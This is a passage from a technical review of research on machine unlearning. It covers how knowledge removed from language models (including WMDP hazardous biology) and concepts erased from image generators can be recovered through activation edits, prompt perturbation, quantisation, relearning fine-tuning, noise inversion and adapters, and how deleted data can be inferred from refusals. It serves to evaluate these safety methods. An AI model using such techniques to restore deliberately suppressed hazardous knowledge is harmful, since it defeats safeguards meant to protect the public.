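Removing the directions restored the RMU model completely. This is hard to explain unless the information was still in the weights, because the edit only removes directions and is the same for all 1,273 questions. The original model helped find the directions but wasn't essential. When Łucki and colleagues instead compared the unlearned model's activations on hazardous questions with its activations on Wikipedia text or general exam questions, removing the resulting directions still brought RMU to 52.5% and 54.6%,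 respectively. When they used the original model, removing the direction at only the three changed layers was enough for full recovery.

NPO held up better, reaching 45.1%. The edit also damaged its other abilities, lowering its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 52.1% to 45.6%. Łucki and colleagues see signs of deeper unlearning in NPO. Alternatively, NPO may spread its change over so many directions that removing one per layer cancels only part of it. The last row of the table supports this second explanation to some extent, since a little further training recovered more than the edit did.

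Setting weights to zero is another change that can hardly add knowledge. The researchers scored each weight by its importance for hazardous text and for general questions, then zeroed the weights that mattered only for hazardous text. These made up 0.9% of the weights for RMU and 2.0% for NPO. Accuracy rose by at least ten points with each method, so some of the zeroed weights must have been suppressing correct answers.

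The suppression seldom looks like an ordinary refusal inside the model. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* tested six unlearning methods on WMDP biology, looking for a direction that controls whether the model declines to answer. It found a clean one only in a variant of RMU, where removing the direction cut refusals from 98% to 0%. An auditor who searches only for hidden refusals would therefore miss most of this suppression.

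### Rounding the weights

Developers often quantise a model to save memory, which rounds its weights to a coarser grid. If unlearning changed the weights only slightly, this rounding can erase much of the change. For a grid with step size $s$, shifting a weight by $|\delta| < s$ changes its rounded value with a probability of about $|\delta|/s$.

For example, suppose four-bit quantisation rounds a block of weights ranging from −0.08 to 0.08 to 16 evenly spaced values. These values are $0.16/15 \approx 0.011$ apart. If unlearning moved each weight by 0.0005, about 95% of the weights would still round to the same value as in the original model.

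The few weights that change move by a full rounding step, about 20 times the size of the unlearning update. Averaged over many weights, the rounded update is therefore about as large as the original, but much noisier. Whether forgotten answers return depends on how robust the suppression is to that noise, so recovery has to be measured, as *Open-MMUnlearning* does with its matched control questions. Recovery by rounding would be strong evidence that the information was still in the weights, because rounding uses no data and can't teach the model anything.

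### Prompts that do the work of an edit

An attacker who can only type prompts can't subtract a direction from the activations, but their text determines what the activations are. If a prompt keeps the disturbance from arising, the later layers receive roughly the same input as before unlearning and produce roughly the same answer. The prefix tuned on six WMDP questions was found by searching for this effect. Editing the activations directly raised RMU's accuracy above the 53.9% reached with the prefix, as expected, because an edit isn't limited to activations that some string of tokens can produce.

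Łucki and colleagues also found a way to recover the forgotten knowledge without an optimised prefix. They inserted stray characters into the test questions, which breaks familiar words into unfamiliar tokens. Inserting the characters at regular intervals made no significant difference to the RMU model's accuracy. They then measured how closely each token's activation aligned with the unlearning direction and inserted characters only where the alignment was high, working through the question until no token exceeded a threshold. This improved accuracy greatly. Since both versions garbled the text, garbling can't explain the improvement, which depended on whether the altered words still triggered RMU's disturbance of the model's activations.

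A plain rewording can work in the same way. In the J.K. Rowling example, the question about Diagon Alley shares few words with the questions a developer would put in the forget set. It may therefore produce activations that unlearning didn't affect, from which the model can still arrive at her name as it did before. This also helps explain why suffixes optimised on an original model work on the version unlearned with NPO, as Yuan and colleagues found.

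Activation steering adds a component, whereas the edits above remove one. In Peleg and colleagues' attack, the attacker takes a question about a forgotten concept and writes a second version with the identifying names replaced. The difference between the activations for the two versions points towards the concept, and the attacker adds this difference to the unlearned model's activations while it answers.

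### The shape of what remains

Peleg and colleagues turn these differences into a test that requires no attack. For a question $q_i$ and $K$ anonymised versions $a_i^{(k)}$, they compute

$$\Delta v_i = h(q_i) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} h\big(a_i^{(k)}\big).$$

Subtracting the anonymised versions should cancel the grammar and leave what the model associates with the names. The differences from many questions should point the same way if the model knows the concept and scatter if it doesn't. The researchers call this scattering fragmentation. For one of their measures, they divide the questions into ten batches, average the differences within each, and take the mean squared distance between the ten directions. The result ranges from 0, when the directions are identical, to 2.

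Across ten language models, questions about Harry Potter scored on average 1.2 lower on this measure than questions about TOFU's fictitious authors. The gap is large, but the models' ignorance of those authors may not be its only cause. The 96 Harry Potter questions concern one fictional world, whereas 100 TOFU questions must cover at least five unrelated authors, because the benchmark has only 20 questions about each. Differences involving five people would point in more directions than differences about one subject, even in a model that knew all five. Questions about a single invented author would make a fairer comparison.

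The results after unlearning don't depend on that comparison. When Peleg and colleagues applied gradient ascent to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, its answers about the forgotten concept no longer shared any wording with the correct ones (a ROUGE-L score of zero), but the fragmentation measure hardly changed. RMU changed it more but didn't erase the pattern. Both results would be expected if gradient ascent mainly changes the output and RMU disturbs the activations.

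However, the geometry poorly predicts which models will leak. Over 44 or 45 unlearned models, more scattered directions went with less recovery when the attacker put examples in the prompt (a rank correlation of −0.51). Two related measures of spread correlated positively with recovery, one by activation steering (+0.48) and the other by optimised suffixes (+0.45). Scatter of this kind therefore seems to hinder the first attack and help the other two. Gradient ascent left the pattern nearly untouched, yet it was the only method that consistently reduced the success of steering to about chance, so an intact pattern may show that some information survives without showing that a given attack can recover it.

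### Relearning from unrelated text

Further training often brings forgotten answers back within a few steps. As the table shows, training on ten examples from the retain set raised the RMU model's score from 29.9% to 61.6%, and training on five from the forget set instead raised it to 62.4%. With 1,000 retain-set examples, all three models recovered fully.

Recovery after training on the retain set is stronger evidence that information stayed in the weights than recovery after training on the forget set. Forget-set examples may teach the model the answers again, though five of them can't contain very much. In the retain-set result, a rise of 31.7 points on 1,273 questions means about 400 more correct answers, and ten passages of harmless biology don't contain 400 facts about dangerous pathogens. The passages also didn't give the RMU model practice at the test, because the researchers trained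 it on plain text. They trained the NPO and refusal-trained models on multiple-choice questions, so part of those gains may come from getting used to the format again.

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied the process using lists of common first names. They trained Llama-2-7B until it had memorised the lists, in which the pair "Anthony Mark" appeared between one and seven times. They then made it unlearn lists of male names until it never produced the pair. Finally, they trained it on passages from those lists that stopped at "Anthony", so this training never included the pair. The table gives the percentage of 100 test prompts for which the model produced the pair again.

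| Training steps | Pair appeared once | 3 times | 5 times | 7 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 12 | 0 | 1 | 17 | 48 |
| 17 | 0 | 23 | 97 | 100 |

The unlearning had lowered the probability of each name in its place but left the association between them intact, so restoring "Anthony" also restored "Mark". The pair that appeared only once serves as a control. If the further training had only made the model more likely to write common male names, "Mark" would sometimes have followed "Anthony" there too. In a related test, training on female names brought the pair back in 20% of cases, and training on gibberish, which contains no information about which name follows "Anthony", did so in 9%.

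In a more realistic test, Hu and colleagues used gradient ascent to make a small model forget ten of TOFU's authors, then trained it on questions about only some of each author's books. When asked to continue a list of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's books after "Promise by the Seine", the unlearned model wrote "Tensor Law". After training on text that mentioned only the first title, it correctly wrote "Le Petit Sultan". The retraining succeeded more than 70% of the time after light unlearning, and less often after longer unlearning.

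Hu and colleagues' results on WMDP are less clear. On a scale from 1 to 10, GPT-4 rated the open-ended answers of a model unlearned with NPO at 1. After further training on general public articles, the model scored 5.08, compared with 5.92 for the original. But relevant answers score higher on this scale, and the unlearned models wrote barely readable text, so a model that had only regained fluent English about biology would also have scored higher. Hu and colleagues could easily restore the multiple-choice answers of models unlearned with RMU, but not their ability to complete sentences.

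*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR)* (2025) suggests why training on text unrelated to the forgotten facts can undo unlearning. According to the paper, the vectors from which unlearning computes its updates contain components unrelated to the target topic. Updates that act on these components disrupt the rest of the model and don't last. That makes sense if the components are used for all kinds of text, because training on almost anything would then repair them and remove the suppression too. The proposed method removes these components before computing the updates, so it acts only on what is specific to the topic.

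### Facts that cannot teach one another

Deeb and Roger designed their main experiment to address the objection that relearning may teach the model the answers. They collected facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the year Juan Carlos became King of Spain and the year Pac-Man came out. They unlearned all of them from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then trained it on 628 of the facts and tested it on the other 157. This training could remove a general tendency not to output such facts, but it could hardly teach the model the 157 it was tested on.

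They used gradient ascent with a retain loss, RMU, and a method that trains the model on wrong answers. The unlearning used ordinary sentences, and the further training and the test used multiple choice, so the test format differed from the one that the model had unlearned. Their recovery rate compares the unlearned model with the original after both have had the same further training:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after training}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after training}}.$$

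This way, any general benefit from practising multiple-choice questions raises both numbers. For facts the model learned in its original training, the rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as unlearning left the model's other abilities mostly intact.

The recovery rate slightly overstates the attack's success because it includes correct guesses. If the original model scored 60%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean the attacked model scored 52.8%. Guessing alone gives 25%, so the attack would have recovered 27.8 of the original model's 35 points above chance, or 79%. Even with this correction, most of the knowledge was still in the weights.

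The random birthdays allowed a stricter check, since they had never appeared in any training data before the experiment. A control model that had never learned them reached at most 31.2% after the same further training, which is a little above chance, partly because the figure is the best of several runs. The RMU model still had a high recovery rate on these facts. This is the cleanest evidence of suppression in the relearning experiments, because the facts were arbitrary and the further training neither contained them nor taught them to the control model.

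The other two methods did much better on the birthdays, with recovery rates below 35%. If the original model knew nearly all of the birthdays, guessing alone would give a rate of 25% to 31%, so little can have survived in a form that this test detects. The test could miss facts that unlearning had hidden separately, each in its own part of the network. An earlier version of the paper had reported recovery here as well, but some names in the data appeared twice with different birthdays. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and the result disappeared.

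Some researchers suspect that facts learned in a brief round of fine-tuning are less deeply embedded in a model, and easier to remove, than facts from its original training. Models also learn about TOFU's invented authors through fine-tuning, and may not store those facts the way they store a famous person's life or the plot of a novel. A method that succeeds on TOFU may therefore fail on the material that developers are usually asked to remove.

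## Why erased concepts stay in the weights of diffusion models

A language model uses the same layers to process a question and generate the answer. A text-to-image model uses one network to encode the prompt and another to generate the image, so a developer can break the connection between the prompt and the image while leaving most of the image network's weights unchanged.

### The word and the picture

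The prompt reaches Stable Diffusion's denoiser only through the cross-attention layers, as one vector of 768 numbers for each token. With $h$ for the features at one point of the image and $c_i$ for the vector of token $i$, such a layer computes

$$o(h)=\sum_i a_i\,W_V c_i,\qquad a_i=\mathrm{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{(W_Q h)\cdot(W_K c_i)}{\sqrt d}\right),$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors being compared. The number $a_i$ sets how strongly the token affects that point, and $W_V c_i$ is what the token contributes. Later layers turn this contribution into a steeple or a doorway. A given prompt produces the same vectors every time, so the differences between one church and the next must come from the starting noise and the denoiser's other weights. The division isn't perfectly clean, since $W_V$ must also hold some information about what the word stands for.

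Methods that compute their edit by formula usually change only $W_K$ and $W_V$, according to Deng and colleagues, while methods that train the model may change other layers too. A simplified formula edit shows how the ability to draw can survive. Suppose a developer wants the vector $c$ for "church" to have the effect that the vector $a$ for "building" has now. The smallest change to a matrix $W$ that does this is

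$$W' = W + \frac{W(a-c)\,c^{\top}}{\lVert c\rVert^2}.$$

Multiplying by $c$ gives $W'c = Wa$, so the word "church" now produces a building. But the edit hasn't put the old signal $Wc$ out of reach. Let $s = a\cdot c/\lVert c\rVert^2$. As long as $s$ isn't zero, the input

$$v=\frac{(1+s)\,c-a}{s}$$

gives $W'v = Wc$ exactly. For $s=0.5$, this is $v = 3c-2a$. The matrix $W$ doesn't appear in the formula for $v$, so a single vector restores the old signal in every edited layer, and the rest of the denoiser draws the church as before.

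UCE's actual formula also protects a list of other concepts, so the algebra doesn't apply exactly. The algebra still suggests why learned words, which can be any vector, work so well at recovering concepts erased with UCE. Beerens and colleagues searched from many random vectors and report that any starting point has an input near it that brings the concept back.

ESD trains the model to break the link between a concept's name and its images, but its loss covers only prompts that name the concept, not the empty prompt. When the prompt is empty, the picture depends only on the starting noise, and a small share of starting noises would lead the original model to draw an erased concept such as a church. An attacker who can find one of these noises doesn't need to name the concept in the prompt.

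### Searching for the starting noise

Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, looked for such noise by running the sampler backwards from a picture of the erased concept. This is possible because the sampler can work without randomness, so that each starting noise always leads to the same picture. One backward step has the form

$$z_t = A_t\,z_{t-1} + B_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c),$$

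where $A_t$ and $B_t$ are known constants. The unknown $z_t$ is on both sides, so the software starts from a guess and refines it. The researchers did this for six concepts and nine erasure methods. They supplied each picture's caption during the search, so they were not yet testing the model without text.

Recreating the picture isn't enough, because the search might end at a pattern that random sampling would practically never produce. They therefore measured how likely the noise was. For a starting noise of $k = 16{,}384$ numbers, the negative log-likelihood is

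$$\mathrm{NLL}(z)=\frac{k}{2}\log 2\pi+\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_i^2.$$

Random noise scores about 23,250, with a standard deviation of about 90. A much lower score is no better than a much higher one. A starting noise of all zeros has the lowest possible score, about 15,000, and produces a poor picture. What matters is the distance from the scores of random noise, which Rusanovsky and colleagues compare for pictures of the erased concept, $E$, and ordinary reference photographs, $R$:

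$$d(E,R)=\frac{\mathrm{EMD}\big(\mathrm{NLL}(E),\mathrm{NLL}(\mathcal N)\big)}{\mathrm{EMD}\big(\mathrm{NLL}(R),\mathrm{NLL}(\mathcal N)\big)}.$$

Here $\mathcal N$ is random noise, and EMD, the earth mover's distance, is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into another. A ratio near 1 means the erased pictures come from noise about as typical as the noise that produces the reference photographs. Successful erasure should make the ratio large. The table compares ESD models with the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 and gives the share of recreated pictures in which a classifier found the concept.

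| Concept | Ratio, ESD | Ratio, original | Detected, ESD | Detected, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 2.00 | 2.06 | 96% | 96% |
| Parachute | 2.43 | 2.17 | 98% | 96% |
| Garbage truck | 1.86 | 1.98 | 84% | 82% |
| Tench (a fish) | 0.42 | 0.52 | 78% | 78% |
| Van Gogh | 1.77 | 1.76 | 88% | 88% |

The original model can generate all five concepts, yet its ratios are almost the same as those of the erased models. A ratio of 2 for churches therefore can't be a sign of forgetting. Rusanovsky and colleagues conclude that the concepts persist, but the table would look the same if the search could recreate any picture with any model.

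To check this, they cut a picture of a church into small patches, shuffled them and searched for noise that would recreate the result. The noise scored 23,890, about seven standard deviations above the average for random noise, compared with 23,050 for the intact picture. The recreated picture was also much less accurate, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 15 decibels instead of 26. So the search doesn't recreate every arrangement of pixels equally well. But a shuffled picture is full of sharp edges that photographs don't have. A model trained on houses and towers but no churches would probably also fail to recreate the shuffled picture, and might still recreate the intact church.

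Many different starting noises can also produce nearly the same picture. Rusanovsky and colleagues began the search from ten unrelated photographs for each target and found noises far apart from one another that all led to nearly the same picture. ESD did affect the result in this test, with a ratio for churches of 4.47, compared with 2.94 for the original model. The test used only five target pictures per concept.

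A later paper, *TINA* (2026), describes a search that uses an empty prompt instead of a caption, and takes the search's success as proof that current methods "merely obscure concepts". Five months later, *TINA+*, an extended version of that work by Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reported a serious problem with this kind of search. It could recreate the target even with a randomly initialised model, which had never learned anything, because the search was unconstrained and could supply the picture itself.

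Their remedy is to check the whole route from picture to noise. Adding noise to an image $z_0$ in the normal way gives, on average,

$$\mathbb E\,\lVert z_t\rVert^2=\bar\alpha_t\lVert z_0\rVert^2+(1-\bar\alpha_t)\,k,$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ is the share of the original signal left at step $t$. The false routes fall far below this value, so the new search penalises them. Xiang and colleagues report that the penalty suppresses the false reconstructions and that the search still recovers concepts from models treated with twelve erasure methods. This is better evidence than the earlier result, though a random network is an easy control to beat. It holds no information about pictures of any kind, whereas the question is whether the erased model holds more about churches than a competent model that never saw one.

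### Redirecting a concept or damaging it

Lu and colleagues distinguish two ways erasure might work. It may interfere with guidance, so that the prompt no longer leads to the concept even though the model could still generate it. Or it may destroy the concept by making images of it unlikely whatever the input. In the second case, the prompt still guides the model towards the concept, and the model generates the closest image it can.

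The tests covered seven erasure methods on ten objects and three art styles. Gradient ascent and task vectors work as they do for language models, but use pictures of the concept. STEREO trains against adversarial prompts, and RECE repeatedly finds vectors that bring the concept back and edits them out by formula. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased concept, and the last column gives the percentage for concepts the model was supposed to keep.

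| Method | Name as prompt | Learned word | Finishing a picture after 5 steps | After 10 steps | Extra noise | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
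| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |

The original model scored 78% on these other concepts. UCE lowered that score by about three points and gradient ascent by about 26. The three methods that best resisted the learned word also did the most damage to other concepts. General damage doesn't explain all of their resistance, because gradient ascent left the model with two-thirds of its ability on other concepts but almost none on the erased one. Resistance also depends on which layers a method edits. The learned word succeeded about half as often against ESD-u, which changes layers outside cross-attention, as against ESD-x, though the two methods did almost the same damage to other concepts.

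Lu and colleagues tested whether an erased model could finish a picture that the original model had started. The original model ran the first five or ten of 50 denoising steps, and the erased model ran the rest, starting from a picture that already contained some of the erased concept. STEREO's rise from 3.2% with five steps to 21.2% with ten may show that it left some knowledge in place, but the original model's five extra steps also supplied more of the picture.

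The extra-noise test gives the model no such help. The prompt is just the concept's name, and the software adds random noise after every denoising step:

$$\tilde x_{t-1}=(\tilde x_t-\alpha\epsilon_D)+\eta\epsilon,$$

where $\alpha\epsilon_D$ is the noise that the denoiser removes, $\epsilon$ is fresh noise, and $\eta$ sets its strength. Lu and colleagues drew 24 pictures per prompt and let an image-text model choose the closest match. That helps lucky pictures, but much of the effect appeared without unusual amounts of noise. The standard sampler that works without randomness produced the erased concepts close to 0% of the time. Another standard sampler, which adds a normal amount of noise, produced them 13% of the time with ESD-u, 17% with UCE and 20% with ESD-x. A user could therefore bring back some erased concepts by changing a common setting. A model with no idea what a golf ball looks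 like shouldn't draw one more often because its sampler is noisier, so this is some of the clearest evidence that these three methods only redirect the concept.

The replacement pictures fit the same division. As gradient ascent or the task-vector method became stronger, it tended to produce the same substitute each time, whereas ESD produced varied pictures, much as an empty prompt would. The division isn't strict, though. The task-vector model resisted attacks that used learned words, but it still filled in a recognisable *Starry Night* when Lu and colleagues masked the middle of the painting.

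Erasing a concept also damages related ones. After erasing Van Gogh with gradient ascent or STEREO, Lu and colleagues saw changes in pictures of churches and in Picasso's style. How much of this damage a developer should accept depends on what they mean to erase. Nobody has settled whether a model without Van Gogh should still be able to paint like Edvard Munch, and a method that preserves the model's ability to paint like Munch probably also preserves much of what the model needs to paint like Van Gogh.

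### Return after harmless fine-tuning

Language models can regain forgotten answers when trained on other material, and Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) found the same in image models in *Unstable Unlearning*. In their main test, they erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then fine-tuned the model on pictures of other celebrities. In another test, they erased cars, ships and birds and fine-tuned on other objects. The researchers did not choose either set of pictures to undo the erasure. The table gives the percentage of pictures showing the erased person or object before and after fine-tuning.

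| Method | Celebrities | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 |
| SDD (similar to ESD) | 55.6 → 96.5 | 0.0 → 35.5 |
| SalUn (retrains the most relevant weights) | 36.3 → 93.9 | 83.1 → 91.3 |
| ScissorHands | 7.5 → 89.3 | 39.9 → 99.9 |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 → 69.3 | 0.2 → 99.5 |
| MACE (formula edit plus training) | 4.2 → 39.1 | 4.5 → 3.3 |
| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 2.3 → 3.0 |

The celebrity results are the strongest evidence of residual information in this part of the literature. A model might construct a car from what it learned about trucks, but it can't derive Jennifer Aniston's face from portraits of other people. If the erased models had lost these faces, fine-tuning would have trained them to generate some face for each name, and the detector would almost never have matched it to the right person. For models erased with ESD, the detector matched the face to the right person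 95% of the time.

UCE resisted fine-tuning very well here, yet in Lu and colleagues' tests it was the method most vulnerable to learned words. Both results make sense if UCE leaves the concept in the denoiser and firmly blocks one route to it. Fine-tuning on other names would not reopen that route, but a learned word would reach the concept by a different one. Resistance to fine-tuning therefore doesn't prove that a concept has been removed.

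After fine-tuning, models sometimes generated an erased concept that the prompt hadn't mentioned. For example, a model with cars erased generated one when prompted for an aeroplane. Recovery can also be quick. After MACE erased ten celebrities from a model, 20 training steps on 250 pictures brought some of them back.

Suriyakumar and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation based on a linear denoiser, which predicts the noise in $x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$ as $Wx_t$. The gradient of its squared error is

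$$\nabla_W\mathcal L_t=2\big(W\Sigma_t-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,I\big),$$

where $\Sigma_t=\mathbb E[x_tx_t^\top]$. Let $P_{\mathcal C}$ project onto the directions that belong to the erased concept, and suppose erasure was complete, so that $P_{\mathcal C}W=0$. Then

$$P_{\mathcal C}\nabla_W\mathcal L_t=-2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,P_{\mathcal C}.$$

As long as there is noise to remove, further training always puts something back into the erased directions. Suriyakumar and colleagues derive a bound that also depends on how far the new training overlaps with those directions, and conclude that any overlap makes some return inevitable. But their proof assumes that nothing of the concept is left. Whatever fills the erased directions afterwards comes from the fine-tuning pictures, which don't include the erased celebrities. The linear model can therefore explain why erased weights start changing again, but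 not why a particular face comes back, which requires that the face survived somewhere in the weights.

### Six pictures and a small adapter

Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Self-Regeneration*, restore a concept with pictures of the concept itself. They run six pictures backwards through the erased model to a noisy intermediate stage, blend the results to get 33 training images, and use these to train a low-rank adapter (LoRA). The adapter leaves each weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds a small correction,

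$$W' = W+\beta BA,$$

where $B$ and $A$ are narrow matrices, here of rank 4, and $\beta$ scales their effect. Training takes about 15 minutes. The table gives the percentage of 50 ordinary prompts that produced the concept before and after.

| Method | Parachute | Church | Garbage truck | Van Gogh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 6 → 82 | 14 → 76 | 2 → 50 | 16 → 28 |
| FMN | 52 → 96 | 52 → 88 | 46 → 72 | 32 → 52 |
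| SPM | 26 → 74 | 44 → 86 | 4 → 24 | 64 → 68 |
| SalUn | 8 → 86 | 10 → 66 | 2 → 52 | – |
| AdvUnlearn | 2 → 6 | 0 → 18 | 0 → 8 | 6 → 6 |
| ScissorHands | 2 → 2 | 0 → 2 | 0 → 0 | – |

The method also worked on FLUX, a newer and much larger generator. Parachutes appeared in 61% of pictures after ESD had reduced them to 0%, and UCE's rate rose from 35% to 59%. Van Gogh's style came back less readily than Polowczyk and colleagues suggest. It was detected in six more of 50 pictures with ESD, and in no more with UCE or AC. They say their style classifier may have trouble with such intense pictures. That is possible, but it would leave only a few examples as evidence that the style was recovered.

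Some researchers call quick recovery a sign of short-term forgetting and slow recovery a sign of long-term forgetting, in which the model has replaced the original knowledge. AdvUnlearn is a clear exception because it changes only the text encoder, so anyone could restore everything by putting the public encoder back. The adapter's failure to recover parachutes shows that the altered encoder is hard to work with, but it doesn't show whether parachutes are still in the model.

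ScissorHands also resisted recovery, but apparently because it damaged the model as a whole. After it erased parachutes, the model's Fréchet inception distance (FID), a standard measure of how far generated images are from real photographs, was 69, compared with 17 for the original model (lower is better). Suriyakumar and colleagues, who concentrated on settings that kept the model useful, found that objects erased by the same method returned in 99.9% of pictures. Together, these results suggest that ScissorHands removes a concept reliably only when it also ruins much of the model's other output.

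An adapter trained on pictures of parachutes could be teaching the model about parachutes again instead of recovering what it already knew. Polowczyk and colleagues address this possibility with a test on explicit content. Training on pictures of adults of one sex also restored explicit pictures of the other, which supports recall because the training pictures did not show the other sex. The researchers did not try the adapter on a model that had never learned the concept.

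### A model that never saw the concept

An image generator trained on little or no art may still be able to imitate an artist's style after further training on a few examples. In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) trained a generator on about nine million photographs, after filtering out paintings and drawings as far as they could. They found no paintings in a manual check of 10,000 of the remaining pictures. They then trained adapters on between 9 and 50 works by each of 17 artists. When people compared the results with images Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated from the artist's name, 76.2% preferred the adapted model's version of the style.

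The adapter needed only a few examples because the model had already learned enough about colour, light and shape from photographs. Recovering a style by training on a handful of paintings is therefore weak evidence that an erased model had kept it.

Ren and colleagues also tried StyleAligned, a technique that copies the style of a reference picture without training any weights. It scored 0.47 for style similarity on Stable Diffusion and only 0.22 on the art-free model, so exposure to art helps. But Stable Diffusion also scored 0.22 when given only the artist's name. An attack that includes a reference painting could therefore reach that level on a model that retains nothing about the artist.

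The right control for an attack that recovers churches from an erased model would be a model retrained on the same data, excluding every picture of a church. Both models would be put through the same searches for starting noise, learned words and adapters. If the retrained model produced churches just as easily, it would be assembling them from towers, arched windows and stone walls, and the attack would not be evidence that the erased model had kept churches in its weights.

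None of the experiments on Stable Diffusion described here included this control. The closest are the small digit models that Pham and colleagues trained with and without one of the digits, and the random network that Xiang and colleagues used. Computing time is less of an obstacle than it was. Ren and colleagues' generator took 11,432 GPU-hours to train, compared with 150,000 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, so a laboratory could train two models of that size, one on images that include churches and one on images that don't, in about a sixth of the original's computing time.

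## What unlearning itself reveals about the deleted data

Someone who doesn't know what a developer deleted may be able to infer it from how the model changed. Suppose a clinical assistant answers ordinary questions about a patient but refuses one about HIV treatment. The refusal suggests that somebody had a reason to remove the subject, even though it contains no medical information.

### Searching for the forgotten question

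Au, Kurmanji and colleagues use the HIV example in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026). Their attack, Targeted Active Search, needs only text replies from the unlearned model. The attacker doesn't have the original model or a list of suspected deletions, but does have the questions in the retain set.

The attacker turns those questions into templates by replacing each name with a blank. In TOFU, a question asking for Chukwu Akabueze's birthplace and a differently worded one about Evelyn Desmet's become the same template, "Where was … born?". A language model merges 3,606 differently worded templates into 74, and the attacker keeps the 30 that ask for a short fact. The attacker stores the names separately and can then combine any name with any template. To detect refusals, the attacker checks each reply against a list of typical phrases and measures its similarity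 to known refusals.

For each name, the attack keeps two running totals, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which both start at 1. A refusal adds 4 to $\alpha$, and an answer adds 1 to $\beta$. Refusals count for more because they are rare for names the developer left alone. The estimated suspicion is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

If the model refuses eight of ten questions containing a name, that name's score is $33/36 \approx 0.92$. If it refuses only one of ten, the score is $5/15 \approx 0.33$. Question templates have their own totals, but refusals count against them, so a template that the model refuses whatever the name soon drops out of use. When a question contains two names, they share the credit for a refusal.

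After a first round that covers the pool broadly, the attack uses Thompson sampling. It draws a random value from the distribution that each pair of totals describes, then asks the question formed by the highest-scoring name and template. Names that have appeared in few questions have wide distributions, so the attack still picks them sometimes. These names can also look more suspicious than they should, since a name whose only question was refused already scores $5/6 \approx 0.83$. The attack therefore uses the last tenth of its budget to ask the same number of questions about each leading candidate, using the same templates. Finally, it puts the name it has identified into every template and keeps the questions that the model refuses.

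Au and colleagues tested three language models and three unlearning methods, NPO, DPO and LUNAR. DPO trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the forgotten answer. LUNAR moves the activations for forgotten questions towards those for questions the model really can't answer. Besides TOFU, they used DUSK, where the forget and retain sets overlap, and PISTOL, where the target is an ordered pair of names.

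| | DUSK | PISTOL | TOFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten name or pair identified | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Recall (share of forgotten questions rebuilt) | 0.861 | 0.954 | 0.873 |
| Precision (share of rebuilt questions that were forgotten) | 0.680 | 0.658 | 0.576 |
| Queries allowed | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 |

At this precision, between a third and two-fifths of the rebuilt questions were false alarms. The recall also depends on a loose standard for matches. The judge counted a rebuilt question as correct if it concerned the same person and general topic, so a question about someone's date of birth could match one about whether their birth details are documented.

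The attack identified the target in all 27 runs on each benchmark, but every run on a benchmark had the same target, such as the invented author Jaime Vasquez on TOFU. When the researchers had models forget two people at once, using four different pairs, the attack always ranked both above everyone else. In 26 of the 36 runs, it also correctly inferred that two people had been forgotten.

The reported saving in queries comes mostly from using fewer templates. The baseline on TOFU tries all 804,138 combinations of 223 names and 3,606 templates, but the attack uses only 30 templates. That leaves 6,690 combinations, and the attack may use 5,000 of them. A version that stops early needs 2,488.

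The assumption about retained questions matters more. In these tests, the developer deleted only some facts about each target, so the target's name still appeared in the questions the attacker held. If a developer deleted everything about an author, the author's name would not appear in those questions. Outsiders also rarely have a company's retained data, although they could guess many names and templates.

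Models that score well on ordinary tests can still be vulnerable to this attack. On PISTOL, the NPO models' replies shared no words with the forgotten answers, yet the attack rebuilt 96.1% of the forgotten questions. The attack recovered less from LUNAR models, with an average recall of 0.780 compared with 0.943 for NPO, but its precision was higher (0.799 against 0.530) because fewer harmless questions drew refusals. Refusing more widely doesn't necessarily hide the target. On PISTOL, the models also refused questions about related pairs, which misled an exhaustive search in 11% of runs but didn't mislead the targeted search.

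### Traces in the gradients

Unlearned data is harder to identify this way when the model gives plausible wrong answers. *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* (Deepak, Mou and colleagues, 2025) tests versions of Llama-2-7B that had each unlearned a single question and answer from TOFU or RWKU. The attacker must pick the unlearned question from a list. When GPT-4 read the model's replies to five candidate questions, it chose correctly 22.5% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. Attacks based on the model's loss did no better.

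With access to the weights, the result was very different. The unlearning had trained a low-rank adapter and left the other weights fixed. In *FUMA*, another version of the paper, the same researchers describe ranking each candidate question $q$ by the ratio

$$\frac{\lVert\nabla_{\text{adapter}}\mathcal L(q)\rVert}{\lVert\nabla_{\text{other weights}}\mathcal L(q)\rVert},$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the model's loss. This identified the unlearned question 99% of the time among five candidates and 98% among 1,000. In a further test, the attack first narrowed down the topics and then searched their questions, and it found the right one out of 2,878 in 27 of 30 models.

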